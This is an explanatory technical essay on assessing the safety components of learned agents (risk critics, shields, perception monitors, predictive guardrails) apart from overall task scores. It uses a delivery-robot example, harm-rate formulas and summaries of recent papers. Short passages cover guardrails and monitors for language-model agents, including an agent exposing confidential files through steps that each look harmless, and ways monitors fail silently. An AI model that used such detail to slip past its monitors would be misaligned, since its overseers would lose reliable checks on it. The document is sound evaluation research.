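# Assessing the Safety Components of Learned Autonomous Systems Separately from Overall Performance

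## Safety components inside a learned agent

A learned agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in a way it learned from data, rather than by following rules a programmer wrote. Examples include self-driving cars, robot arms, and language models that operate a computer for someone. Many of these agents contain a safety component, which is any part that estimates danger, raises an alarm, or blocks or replaces an action. Engineers call these parts critics, shields, monitors or guardrails, depending largely on their field.

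Developers mostly rely on end-to-end evaluation, in which they judge an agent as a single object by outcomes such as tasks finished, parcels delivered or accidents. A buyer or regulator can learn something about the whole machine from a good result, but it is less clear how much they can learn about the safety component inside it. Stating that question precisely requires a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error.

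### Return, cost and the constrained objective

Consider a wheeled robot that delivers parcels along city pavements. At any moment the robot is in some state: its position and speed, the kerb, the people nearby. Its policy, the part of the agent that chooses actions, picks a speed and a direction. Formally, a policy π assigns to each state s a probability distribution π(a | s) over the available actions a. Each action earns a reward r, say 1 when a parcel reaches the right doorstep and 0 otherwise. The return is the total reward that the agent collects in an episode (for the robot, one trip). Its expected value over many trips of T steps is the usual measure of task performance:

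J_r(π) = E[r_0 + r_1 + … + r_(T−1)]

Cost is a separate count or sum of safety violations in an episode. The robot might incur a cost of 1 each time it touches a person. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) states that reward measures task performance and cost measures safety. A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for every collision, but the size of the penalty would then determine how many extra parcels make up for a collision.

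With the two quantities apart, the designer can state the constrained objective:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J_c(π) is the expected cost of an episode and d is the limit that the designer will accept. The standard framework for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes in detail. Both expectations refer to the real environment, and the agent does not know how that environment works, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes explicit. The designer therefore cannot calculate J_c for a robot on a real pavement and has to estimate it from trips.

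*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) stresses that the constraint gives only statistical guarantees, because it limits the average and does not forbid any individual violation. If d is 0.01, a robot that touches one person in every hundred trips meets the limit, and so does a robot that touches no one on 999 trips and hits ten people on the next.

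The formula also contains no term for a safety component, so an agent can meet the limit whether its safety component is good, poor or absent.

### One decision, step by step

The robot is travelling at 1.2 metres per second and a parked van hides part of the pavement ahead. Sensors and the software behind them produce an estimate of the state. From this estimate the policy proposes an action, in this case to carry on at the same speed. Before the motors receive the command, a risk estimator scores it. A risk estimator is a safety component that outputs a number or label for how dangerous a state or action is. The agent then compares the score q(s, a) with a threshold τ:

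- if q(s, a) < τ, the robot executes the proposed action a;
- if q(s, a) ≥ τ, the component raises an alarm and the fallback takes over.

The fallback is what the system does after an alarm, such as braking, stopping or handing control to a person. The sensors then deliver a new observation and the loop repeats, typically many times a second.

A risk estimator can be very simple. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) works through a stopping-distance check for a warehouse robot, and the same calculation applies on the pavement. The distance needed to stop is vτ_r + v²/(2b) + m, where v is the speed, τ_r the delay between seeing and braking, b the braking deceleration and m a safety margin. At 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, a deceleration of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 metres. If the van leaves only 0.8 metres of reliably clear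 path, the agent should block the action, however confident the policy is.

Anyone can check that formula, but it applies only where the sensors measure the relevant quantity directly. A laser scanner measures the distance to an obstacle but cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and a machine that stops for everything is of little use. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason why safety requirements for cars cannot rest on simple sensor signals alone. Developers therefore train estimators on examples, but a learned estimator has no comparable formula to check.

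Any estimator with a threshold can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. The miss rate is the share of truly dangerous cases in which the safety component raises no alarm. Lowering the threshold generally reduces misses but increases false alarms, which interrupt more trips.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) shows how much a fallback's effectiveness can depend on the alarm threshold. It reports on a robot arm whose fallback is a protective stop, which sets the motion command to zero and locks the joint brakes. Of 180 runs with a fault, 83 became unsafe without the stop and 19 with it. At another alarm setting, with the same monitor and brakes, 40 became unsafe. The stop only slightly reduced the number of completed tasks, from about 12 of the 180 runs to 10, because the faulty arm rarely finished its task even without the stop.

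The two branches of the loop can look alike from outside, because the parcel may arrive either way. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning and the systems around it, recommends that evaluations of robots running on buffered actions distinguish between timely execution, discarded proposals and actions that a safety layer modified. A count of successful deliveries does not show how often each of these occurred.

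### Kinds of safety component

Most systems broadly follow this loop. They differ mainly in what inputs the safety component uses, how far ahead it predicts, and how its output affects the agent.

A safety critic is a risk estimator learned by reinforcement learning that predicts future cost or the chance of a future violation. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, built one for robots that learn manipulation tasks, including a real arm that inserts a USB plug into a slot beside delicate electronics. The critic takes in two camera images, the arm's own position, velocity and force readings, and the proposed action. Its training target for the risk Q is

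Q(s_t, a_t) = c_t + (1 − c_t) γ E[Q(s_(t+1), a_(t+1))]

where c_t is 1 if a violation occurs at step t and 0 otherwise. If the action causes a violation now, the risk is 1. If it does not, the risk is that of the next state and action, multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Danger thus propagates backwards from a collision to the moves that led up to it.

With γ at 0.95, a collision that is certain to happen ten steps later gets a risk of 0.95^10, or about 0.60. The score is therefore a discounted probability, not the plain probability of a collision. This matters for calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In a calibrated estimator, events given a 10% risk happen about 10% of the time.

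Shithil and Liu's critic also outputs an uncertainty score, which is higher when the training data offer less evidence about the current situation. If either predicted risk or uncertainty reaches its threshold (0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty on the USB task), a recovery policy takes over and steers the arm back towards safer positions. For the USB task, the recovery policy learned from 200 recoveries demonstrated by human operators, with a reward equal to minus the critic's predicted risk. An error in the critic can therefore affect both when the recovery policy takes over and what it has learned to do. Shithil and Liu claim no formal guarantee against violations, since the critic and the recovery policy both learn from finite data.

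A shield applies explicit safety rules to candidate actions. A classical shield blocks any action that breaks the rules, but it needs a complete model of the environment to do this over long horizons. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that does not need a complete model. It works on "options", courses of action lasting several steps, such as driving to the next junction. Its inputs are the state, the option and a set of safety rules written as a logic program. The rules give a probability that each step is safe, and a critic learns from these probabilities how likely the entire option is to finish safely.

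Safety can be considerably lower over many steps than over one. If each step has a 99% chance of being safe, independently of the others, the chance that twenty steps in a row are all safe is only about 82%.

This shield multiplies the policy's probability for each option by the option's estimated safety, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. It has no threshold, so it rules out an option entirely only if the option's estimated safety is zero. Suppose the delivery robot's policy gives probability 0.8 to a short route past a school and 0.2 to a detour, and the shield rates the routes at 0.5 and 1.0. The products are 0.4 and 0.2, so after rescaling the robot still takes the more dangerous school route with probability 0.67, down from 0.8. Ascari and colleagues tested their method on a grid-like city map and assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors, assumptions that don't hold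 for a robot on a pavement.

The components described so far start from an estimate of the state, which may be wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the consequences of actions, describes a hypothetical robot that approaches a hidden obstacle. The robot's internal state loses the obstacle's location, the model predicts a clear path, and the planner selects that path. The robot may not have room to stop when the obstacle reappears. A risk estimator that reads the same internal state would also miss the danger.

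Perception monitors address this weakness. They are a type of runtime monitor, a safety component that checks another component's output during operation and raises an alarm when that output appears hazardous. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) presents one that checks whether an object detector has missed a person. The monitor takes the detector's internal activations for a camera image and a description of the same image from a separate, general-purpose vision model. A trained network maps both into a common space, and the monitor outputs a score for their similarity. A low score means the detector has probably missed someone. The score doesn't indicate where the missed person is or what action to take, so the controller has to choose a fallback, such as slowing down or asking a human operator.

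On 2,693 test images, the detector alone found 64.3% of the people. In the images that the monitor accepted as safe, the detector found 84.5%, which is a large gain but still leaves roughly one person in six undetected.

The last kind, the predictive guardrail, is used in language-model agents, where the dangerous action may be a command or a click. Some harmful sequences consist of steps that each look harmless. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared workspace and later create a public link, exposing confidential data. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to motivate a guardrail that takes in the task instruction, the session history and the proposed action. The guardrail predicts the next state from a compact running summary of the session and computes two scores, one for immediate hazard and one for risk that builds up over the sequence.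 It then allows, holds or blocks the action.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) pursues the same goal by prompting a language model to describe an action's short-term and long-term consequences, list the safety policies it would violate and turn that list into a risk score. If every candidate action scores above the threshold, the agent receives the explanation and must propose another action. The safety component's effect therefore depends partly on how well the agent uses that explanation.

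Zimmermann and colleagues set their threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on a validation set, and Lin and colleagues calibrated theirs on safe sessions alone. Both procedures control how often the component interrupts harmless work, but not the miss rate, which depends on how the component scores the dangerous cases.

### Two meanings of "independent"

People often ask for an independent test of a safety component, and they may mean either of two things.

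A component audit tests a safety component against evidence about real danger, separately from the system's overall score. Besides measuring how well the whole robot learned its tasks, Shithil and Liu counted how many unsafe trajectories the critic flagged and how many safe ones it left alone. On the USB task, with distracting objects and rearranged cables, the critic flagged 57% of the unsafe trajectories, which a success rate would not have shown. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe that existing evaluations of predictive guardrails look mostly at end-to-end outcomes, and they score the predictions separately from the agent's behaviour.

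Or they may mean a test by people who had no part in building the component, or on data that had no part in it. Wang and colleagues raise this point about learned models used as evaluators, which provide useful evidence only if they are sufficiently independent of the system they evaluate. They also warn that shared representations and shared data create common failures. If the delivery robot's policy and its risk estimator both learned from street footage that contained no wheelchairs, both may fail on the same wheelchair, and a test set taken from that footage will not reveal the problem. Held-out data, which developers set aside before training, are a safeguard against a component that has merely memorised its examples, but they do little about a gap in the whole collection.

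An evaluation can be independent of the task score without being independent of the component's developers, or the reverse. Shithil and Liu audited their critic apart from the task score, but they had built the critic themselves. A city inspector who counts the delivery fleet's collisions has no stake in the component but learns nothing about it directly.

Suppose the operator of the delivery robot reports a thousand trips with a high return and a cost below the limit, and the city must decide whether the robot may drive past a school. The report does not give the safety component's miss rate or show whether events assigned a 10% risk happen about 10% of the time. It also does not show whether braking after an alarm prevents the collision, or whether the component contributed to the thousand good trips. The city would need a way to find out these facts about the component, because the overall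 score does not provide them.

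## How one overall score can hide a weak safety component

The operator's report on the delivery robot contains a return and a cost, and the return may barely depend on the safety component. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) compares a robot with and without a shield. The robot's policy is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The shield reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 65.62% to 27.27%, while task success fell only from 62.93% to 61.38%. Someone who saw only the task scores could not tell which robot had the shield. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) likewise reports success rates of about 80% both with and without its safety filter. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent without a shield reached a reasonable reward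 but kept breaking the safety rule throughout its training.

The cost is more informative, but it counts the whole robot's violations, which depend only partly on the quality of the safety component.

### Two unknowns behind one number

Call a situation dangerous if it will end in harm unless the safety component prevents it. Let p be the share of trips that contain such a situation (at most one per trip, for simplicity) and let m be the miss rate. Assume for now that the fallback always works after an alarm. Harm then occurs only when a danger arises and the component misses it, so the harm rate is

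H = p × m

An operator who counts harms observes H, but not p or m. Any values of p and m with the same product fit the count equally well. If H is 0.5 harms per 1,000 trips, a danger might arise on one trip in 2,000 and the component might miss every one, or a danger might arise on every trip and the component might miss only 0.05% of them.

Two less extreme robots show why the difference matters:

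| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Trips with a dangerous situation, home district | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Miss rate | 50% | 5% |
| Harms per 1,000 trips, home district | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harms per 1,000 trips where 1 trip in 100 is dangerous | 5 | 0.5 |

The two robots have identical safety records in their home districts. As long as each stays there, the records are a fair comparison, since a trip by A causes as much harm on average as a trip by B. But the city cannot rely on these records to decide which robot may drive past a school, because in a district where one trip in 100 is dangerous, A causes ten times as much harm as B.

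A longer record would give a more precise value of H but would not solve this problem, because H would still be a product of two unknown factors. The example also favors A by assuming that the miss rate stays the same after the move. An estimator that learned from quiet streets may well have a higher miss rate on busy ones.

### When the alarm comes and does not help

Fallbacks do not always work. Let f be the share of correct alarms after which harm occurs anyway. The harm rate becomes

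H = p × [m + (1 − m) × f]

The bracket is the share of dangerous situations that end in harm, with or without an alarm. If robot B fails to brake in time after one correct alarm in ten, it causes 1.45 harms per 1,000 trips instead of 0.5. About two thirds of those harms follow a correct alarm, so the robot needs better brakes, but a city that looked only at the harm rate might demand a better estimator.

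The VLA experiment included a comparison without the shield. If the episodes in both conditions were equally dangerous, dividing 27.27 by 65.62 estimates the whole bracket at about 42%. This ratio does not separate m from f, because the remaining collisions may have followed hazards that the shield missed or corrections that came too late.

f can be high for reasons other than weak brakes. The alarm may come too late for the robot to stop before reaching the obstacle. The intervention may also put the robot in a state its policy cannot handle. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* compares a filter that slows the robot along its planned path with a control barrier function, a rule that changes the robot's motion to keep it within a safe set of states. The control barrier function often pushed the robot into states unlike those in its training data, and the policy struggled to recover.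 The filter that kept to the path had a 37% higher success rate. These were task failures, not injuries, but a policy is less reliable when it regains control in an unfamiliar state.

A correct warning is also useless if the planner ignores it. Wang and colleagues separate this case from a wrong risk estimate by dividing the path from sensing to harm into six stages:

1. data and observations
2. state and memory
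3. dynamics and imagination, where the system predicts what would follow from each action
4. evaluation and planning
5. action and control
6. feedback and update

They attribute a failure to the earliest stage at which safety-relevant information goes wrong and treat later errors as consequences. Suppose the robot hits a child who steps out from behind the parked van. If the earlier stages worked correctly but the robot's model put the chance of this at 1% when it was really 20%, the failure lies in prediction. If the model gave 20% and the planner proceeded as though the path were clear, the failure lies in planning, and retraining the risk estimator would not fix it. In the formula, the prediction error adds to m and the planning error adds to f.

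Wang and colleagues point out that a collision or a low return cannot by itself show which stage failed first. To find out, an investigator would need records of the observations, state estimates, predicted alternatives, and the actions that the planner chose and the robot carried out.

### Cautious policies and constant alarms

Since p multiplies the whole bracket, a small p keeps the harm rate low however bad the safety component is. A robot that moves at 0.3 metres per second and waits behind every parked van might meet a dangerous situation only once in 100,000 trips. It would then cause at most one harm in 100,000 trips even with its risk estimator disconnected, so its excellent record would not be due to the estimator. If the operator later raised the speed to meet demand, the estimator would be properly tested for the first time while the robot was driving around pedestrians.

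Training can make a policy rely on its safety filter less often. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots for a touchdown game with a safety filter in place, and the policy learns to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. This is sensible because overrides interrupt the task, but it also means that the trained robot's results in the game provide less evidence about how well the filter works.

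A component can also achieve a low miss rate without any skill. One that ignores its sensors and raises an alarm at random in 95% of situations has a miss rate of 5%, the same as robot B's estimator, but its false alarms would stop the robot almost everywhere.

Unless stops lower the return, it won't expose a safety component that keeps stopping a delivery robot. If a remote operator clears each stop and the parcel arrives an hour later, the task score may still record a success. Wang and colleagues name "a hidden reliance on frequent safe stops" as one possible explanation when a planner appears to have become safer.

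*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) shows that a collision count can be misleading without a task score beside it. In its simulations, teams of robots had to cross an arena without hitting obstacles or each other. On one course with three robots and four obstacles, an existing method had collisions in only 4.7% of episodes, but its robots reached none of their goals. The method penalises a robot for approaching any obstacle, and in a crowded crossing every route passes near one.

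### Shields that hide an unsafe policy

A cautious policy can hide a poor safety component, and a good component can also hide a dangerous policy. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) demonstrates its filter on an undertrained driving policy. In four traffic scenarios, the policy alone caused an average of 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions per 30-second run. With the filter, it caused none. The filter worked as intended, but anyone who saw only the filtered runs would have had no reason to suspect the policy. Such a vehicle also has very little margin for error in the filter. If the filter let through 1% of the collisions in the worst scenario, a collision would occur roughly every two minutes.

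*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested the same policies with and without a shield in a two-player version of the video game Snake. Each snake tries to eat all the apples of its own colour before its opponent does, or to cut the opponent off. At every crossing, the shield calculates the lowest achievable probability of a collision within the next 15 steps for each corridor. It blocks corridors where this probability exceeds a threshold. If every corridor exceeds the threshold, it allows only the safest one.

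The experiment used a reward that encouraged reckless play, because a snake has to get close to its opponent to cut it off. One agent trained without a shield, and another trained with a strict shield with a 1% threshold. Two more trained with "informed" shields, one with a 1% threshold and one with a 50% threshold, which also penalized the agent 100 points for every blocked action. Each agent then played 1,000 games with the 1% shield and 1,000 with no shield.

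| Training | Wins with shield | Wins without shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 |
| Shield, 1% threshold | 906 | 698 |
| Informed shield, 1% threshold | 919 | 776 |
| Informed shield, 50% threshold | 925 | 741 |

With the shield on, only 19 wins separate the best of the four agents from the worst, a gap that chance could easily produce, and no agent loses a game through a collision. With the shield off, the gap is 172 wins. The agent that had come first drops to third, and the agent trained without a shield comes first by a wide margin. It had learned from its own crashes, while the shield had prevented the others from crashing in training. The penalties helped, but they did not make up for this missing experience.

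Snake is a toy setting, and the shield had an unusually good model of it. Still, the result shows that a shielded score can reveal little about the underlying policy. *Online Shielding* concludes that a system needs its shield during deployment as well as in training.

Gadipudi and colleagues found a much larger effect and explain its cause. During training, their safety filter replaced each unsafe action with the nearest action that satisfied its collision constraints, so the training data contained no collisions. When they removed the filter, a policy trained with it using a standard algorithm reached 100% of its goals but collided in 98.3% of episodes.

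This happened partly because the filter maps many different proposals to the same safe action. If one policy output would send a robot into a pillar at full speed and another would steer it narrowly past, the filter may turn both into the same gentle turn, with the same reward. The learning algorithm then has no evidence that the full-speed proposal is worse, and may even rate that proposal too highly. When Gadipudi and colleagues trained a policy only on the actions that the robots had executed, the collision rate without the filter dropped to 8.0%.

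The filter also keeps robots away from near-collisions, so the data contain almost no examples of escaping one. Increasing the number of robots in the arena from three to 16 exposed this gap. Both policies then collided in every episode but still reached at least 99.7% of their goals. The full method adds artificial near-collision states to the training data, each labelled with the filter's action for that state. It had no collisions with three robots and collided in 7.0% of episodes with 16.

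Dependence on a shield is common but avoidable, and it varies with the shield's design. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) trained a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. With a shield that used a simple rule to predict the height after the next action, the robot committed no violations in training but was consistently unsafe once the shield was removed. Policies trained with a shield that planned several steps ahead stayed safe without it. The difference is probably because the simple shield sometimes left the policy no permissible action. If every action in a state brings the same penalty for intervention, the penalty teaches the policy little about which action to choose.

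Another option is to withdraw the shield gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) observes that agents rely too heavily on a shield that disappears suddenly. It proposes applying the shield with a probability that declines over time, so that the agent begins to experience the consequences of its unsafe choices.

### Failures with a common cause

Engineers add a safety component hoping it will be right when the policy is wrong. How often this happens depends on whether the two fail on the same occasions, which their individual error rates do not show.

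Suppose the policy fails to react to a pedestrian in 1% of encounters, and the risk estimator also fails in 1%. If the failures are independent, both components fail in 1 encounter out of 10,000. Now suppose half of each component's failures happen in the same 0.5% of encounters, when low sun dazzles a camera they share. Both components then fail in about 50 encounters out of 10,000. The estimator still fails in 1% of encounters overall, but it fails in about half of the encounters where the policy fails.

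A record from midsummer, or from a robot that works only around noon, would contain none of these encounters. The low harm rate in such a record would seem to confirm that the two components back each other up.

A shared internal representation can have the same effect, as with the hidden obstacle that drops out of a robot's internal state. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021), a survey, describes monitors that use an object detector's own feature maps, part of its internal activations, to find objects it missed. Such a monitor can learn the typical signs of a miss, but it will probably also miss a cyclist who leaves no trace in the feature maps.

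The robot cannot resolve this by checking its prediction against the ground truth, which here is whether a person is really standing there. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) notes that the ground truth is unavailable while the system is running, and lists redundancy as one remedy, such as comparing the prediction with data from another type of sensor. For example, low sun that dazzles a camera leaves a laser scanner largely unaffected, but the scanner has its own blind spots and, like the camera, cannot see through a parked van.

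Wang and colleagues also recommend that layers of protection use at least partly independent evidence. In their six-stage scheme, a corrupted camera image is a failure of data and observations. If the planner and the safety filter both depend on that image, the failure affects both at once. An investigator who examined only the final stages would find that both components had responded reasonably to false information about the street.

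### After an update

Developers of learned agents change them often, and an update can alter every term in the formula. A new policy may take the robot into dangerous situations more often, or into new kinds that the risk estimator was not trained on and the fallback was not tested in. Suppose an update teaches robot B to save time by cutting between parked cars. Before the update, B met 1 dangerous situation per 100 trips, and the estimator missed 5% of them. The new habit adds 2 more per 100 trips, and the estimator misses 20% of those. Even with perfect brakes, B's rate of harm rises from 0.5 to 4.5 per 1,000 trips. The safety component itself has not changed, and the increase could not be predicted from B's record before the update.

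A safety filter that doesn't match the policy can be worse than no filter. *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026) measured how often robots completed a movement safely while handling soft objects. In a transport task, the policy alone was safe in 57.8% of runs. Adding a filter that was prepared in advance and did not adapt to the current policy reduced this to 18.2%, while a filter that kept adapting raised it to 80.2%. The order was the same in a gathering task, with 45.5% for the policy alone, 27.3% with the fixed filter and 63.6% with the adaptive one. The paper concludes that the filter has to adapt to the current policy and to the environment. However, an adaptive filter is harder to assess, because it keeps changing and its past results may not fully describe its current behavior.

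Updates can also damage an agent's knowledge of danger while improving its task score. Wang and colleagues describe how changing a predictive model can alter which plans appear feasible, even though the planning code stays the same. They found studies that measure whether updated models retain old skills, but these studies report task results, which do not show whether previously safe behaviour is still safe.

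The safety component may add to the problem through the logs. When it overrides the policy, there are two actions to record, the one the policy proposed and the one the robot executed. If developers pair the proposed action with the outcome and train a model of the robot's physics on those pairs, the model learns that driving at the pedestrian ends with the robot standing safely at the kerb. That prediction could be valid for a model of the whole system, override included, as long as the override stays the same. If the safety component changes, the prediction may be wrong in exactly the situations where the robot used to need the override.

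## What benchmark averages and accident-free records can show

Researchers compare methods for safe reinforcement learning on shared benchmarks, which are simulated tasks with fixed reward and cost functions. They usually report the trained policy's mean return and mean cost. Similarly, companies with vehicles on the road publish the number of accidents over a given number of miles. Both kinds of average cover many situations, most of which don't require the safety component.

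### What mean cost leaves out

Suppose the delivery robot's cost goes up by 1 for every second it touches a person. Brushing past ten people for one second each and pushing one person along for ten seconds both add up to a cost of 10.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure that separates these cases. They call it expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC, and apply it to training, when an agent is still trying things out. The calculation has three steps:

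1. For each episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. Within each batch of episodes, keep the largest of these values.
3. Average over the batches, or over only the worst of them.

One of the test tasks, Circle2D, rewards an agent for getting as near as possible to the centre of a forbidden circle. An episode lasts 50 steps, and each step inside the circle adds a cost of 1. On the hardest level, two established algorithms, CPO and WCSAC, both had a cost rate of 0.11 per step over the whole of training. In the last third of training, however, CPO had an EMCC of 0.20 and WCSAC had 0.50. In a 50-step episode, this corresponds to a stay inside the circle of about 10 steps for CPO and about 25 for WCSAC. If anything, the comparison favours WCSAC, because CPO's value takes the worst of ten episodes in each batch, while WCSAC collected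 its episodes one at a time.

WCSAC may still be the better choice, because after training its policy had a mean cost of 0.01 per episode, while CPO's had 8.28, well above the limit of 5. Long violations during training harm nobody in a simulator, but they matter a great deal if the robot learns on a real pavement. Each of these values is an average over only three training runs.

EMCC can also miss unsafe behavior. Late in training on the same level, TRPO-Lag had the lowest EMCC of the five algorithms, 0.19, although it took the shortest path straight through the forbidden zone. Its final policy had a mean cost of 9.00. Eckel and colleagues therefore advise reading EMCC alongside the mean cost curve.

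Mean cost per episode can also be low because the episodes are short. A delivery robot whose trip ends at the first collision, for example, cannot cause a second one on that trip. In a task with a simulated hopping robot, where episodes could end early, TRPO-Lag had a consistently lower mean cost than SAC-LB in the first third of training. But its episodes were much shorter, and its longest violations took up a larger share of them (an EMCC of 0.85 against 0.76).

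Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, want evaluations to check the safety constraint at every decision step, and they compare algorithms by how well each learns zero-cost policies. This standard avoids the averaging problem because costs are never negative, so they can add up to zero only if each of them is zero. But it gives the same score of zero to an agent that kept two metres away from everyone and an agent that missed someone by a centimetre.

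### Grading trips that ended without a collision

A fault can shrink safety margins without measurably increasing collisions. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing a junction without traffic lights. In about half of them, they fed the car's controller one of six kinds of false perception. Five kinds significantly raised the odds of a collision. The sixth, called linear drift, significantly reduced the distance to the nearest vehicle but produced no statistically significant rise in collisions. An evaluator who counted only collisions would have had no reason to repair this fault.

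*Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FutureRisk to grade such trips. FutureRisk is a score between 0 and 1 for a stretch of driving that has already happened. It uses the recorded paths of the car and everyone around it over four seconds, so it cannot be used to warn a car in motion.

For each nearby road user, the calculation starts from a formula for the time that the car needs in order to stay safe:

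τ = reaction time + closing speed / available deceleration + a pad for uncertainty

With illustrative values of 1 second, 10 m/s, 5 m/s² and 0.2 seconds, τ is 3.2 seconds. A neural network then adjusts this time to the circumstances and expresses it as a probability distribution. Its median must stay between half and twice the formula's value, here 1.6 to 6.4 seconds, which keeps the learned estimate close to a quantity that an engineer can check.

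A separate output of the network estimates when a critical event occurs. Luo and colleagues count a collision as critical, and also any braking or swerving harder than the 95th percentile for that type of encounter. The risk from one road user is then roughly the probability that the critical event comes sooner than the required safety time. After a further learned correction, again within fixed limits, the risks from all J road users combine into the score:

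R = 1 − (1 − R_1)(1 − R_2) … (1 − R_J)

Two road users with risks of 0.3 and 0.2 give a combined score of 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. Each additional road user raises the score, so Luo and colleagues compare trajectories only when the surrounding traffic is the same.

The first test compared FutureRisk scores with collisions in 1,656 held-out scenes from DeepAccident, a collection of simulated traffic accidents. FutureRisk reached an AUROC of 0.793. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen scene with a collision gets a higher score than a randomly chosen scene without one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best older measure, which calculates the time to collision from both parties' current motion, reached 0.685.

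The evidence is thinner for trips without a collision, which are the trips such a score is needed for. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a true value for the risk of a near miss, so they used two substitutes. The first is the force of the hardest evasive manoeuvre by either party. Its rank correlation with FutureRisk was 0.276 across 6,630 collision-free scenes, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Some of those scenes came from the network's training data, but the correlation was higher, at 0.436, on 3,333 scenes from a different dataset. The second substitute, a geometric safety margin, had a correlation of 0.290. It exists for only 286 scenes, in which the outlines of two road users overlap even though the dataset lists no collision.

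Neither correlation is strong. An older rule-based measure correlated more strongly with evasive manoeuvres than FutureRisk did on the first dataset, at 0.363, but less strongly with the geometric margin, at 0.122.

Another experiment by Luo and colleagues shows why collisions alone are a poor test of a risk score. When they retrained the network without teaching it the timing of critical events, it became slightly better at picking out collisions (AUROC rose from 0.793 to 0.821) but much worse at ranking near misses (its correlation with evasive manoeuvres fell from 0.276 to 0.082).

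They also scored four driving planners on 13 to 15 short clips each. FutureRisk and the collision rate ranked the same two planners as safest but put the other two, UniAD and VAD, in opposite orders. In one clip, UniAD collided after 0.6 seconds, while VAD came within 3.4 metres of another road user but did not hit it within the four seconds. The collision rate counts this as one failure and one success. FutureRisk gives both a very high risk, 0.962 for UniAD and 0.975 for VAD, which seems more sensible.

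However, Luo and colleagues wrongly attribute the gap between the two planners' mean scores, 0.382 and 0.423, almost entirely to this clip. The planners' scores on the clip differ by only 0.013, which accounts for less than 0.001 of the gap when averaged over 15 clips. The gap seems to vanish in their calculation because they removed the clip from VAD's mean but not from UniAD's. Even without this error, 15 clips would be too few to rank planners with confidence.

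FutureRisk uses many trips that look identical in a collision count, but it still measures the driving of the whole car rather than the performance of its onboard risk estimator.

### The rule of three

Real operators often have few accidents to count, or none. A simple calculation shows how much a clean record rules out.

Suppose an event has probability q on each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no events at all is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. If q were any higher, a clean record would require luck of less than one in twenty. Solving (1 − q)^n = 0.05 gives

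q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It is accurate for large n, but the exact expression is better for fewer than about 30 trials.

Robot A met a dangerous situation on one trip in 1,000, and its safety component missed half of those situations. If it completes 6,000 trips without harm, the rule gives an upper bound of 3/6,000, or 0.5 harms per 1,000 trips. This is A's true rate, and about one in twenty robots with that rate would complete 6,000 trips without harming anyone.

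The same 6,000 trips contain only about six dangerous situations. If there were exactly six and none ended in harm, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%. The operator would not know the exact number, which varies by chance, and allowing for this variation raises the bound to 50%. If the operator does not know how often danger arises, the record sets no limit on the miss rate, because the robot may have met no danger.

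A tester who deliberately presents the component with dangerous cases needs far fewer trials than one who waits for danger to arise on ordinary trips. The table shows how many dangerous cases the component must handle without a miss to support a given bound, and how many trips each of the two robots from the previous section would make on its home streets, on average, before meeting that many dangers.

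| Dangerous cases, no misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Trips needed, robot A | Trips needed, robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 6,000 | 600 |
| 59 | 5% | 59,000 | 5,900 |
| 299 | 1% | 299,000 | 29,900 |

If the component misses one case, the tester needs 93 cases instead of 59 for the same 5% bound.

A bound on the miss rate is also more useful to the city deciding about the route past the school. Provided that the robot's brakes work, the city can combine this bound with an estimate of how often danger arises there to calculate an upper limit on the expected harm. It cannot do this with the 6,000 harm-free trips from a quiet district.

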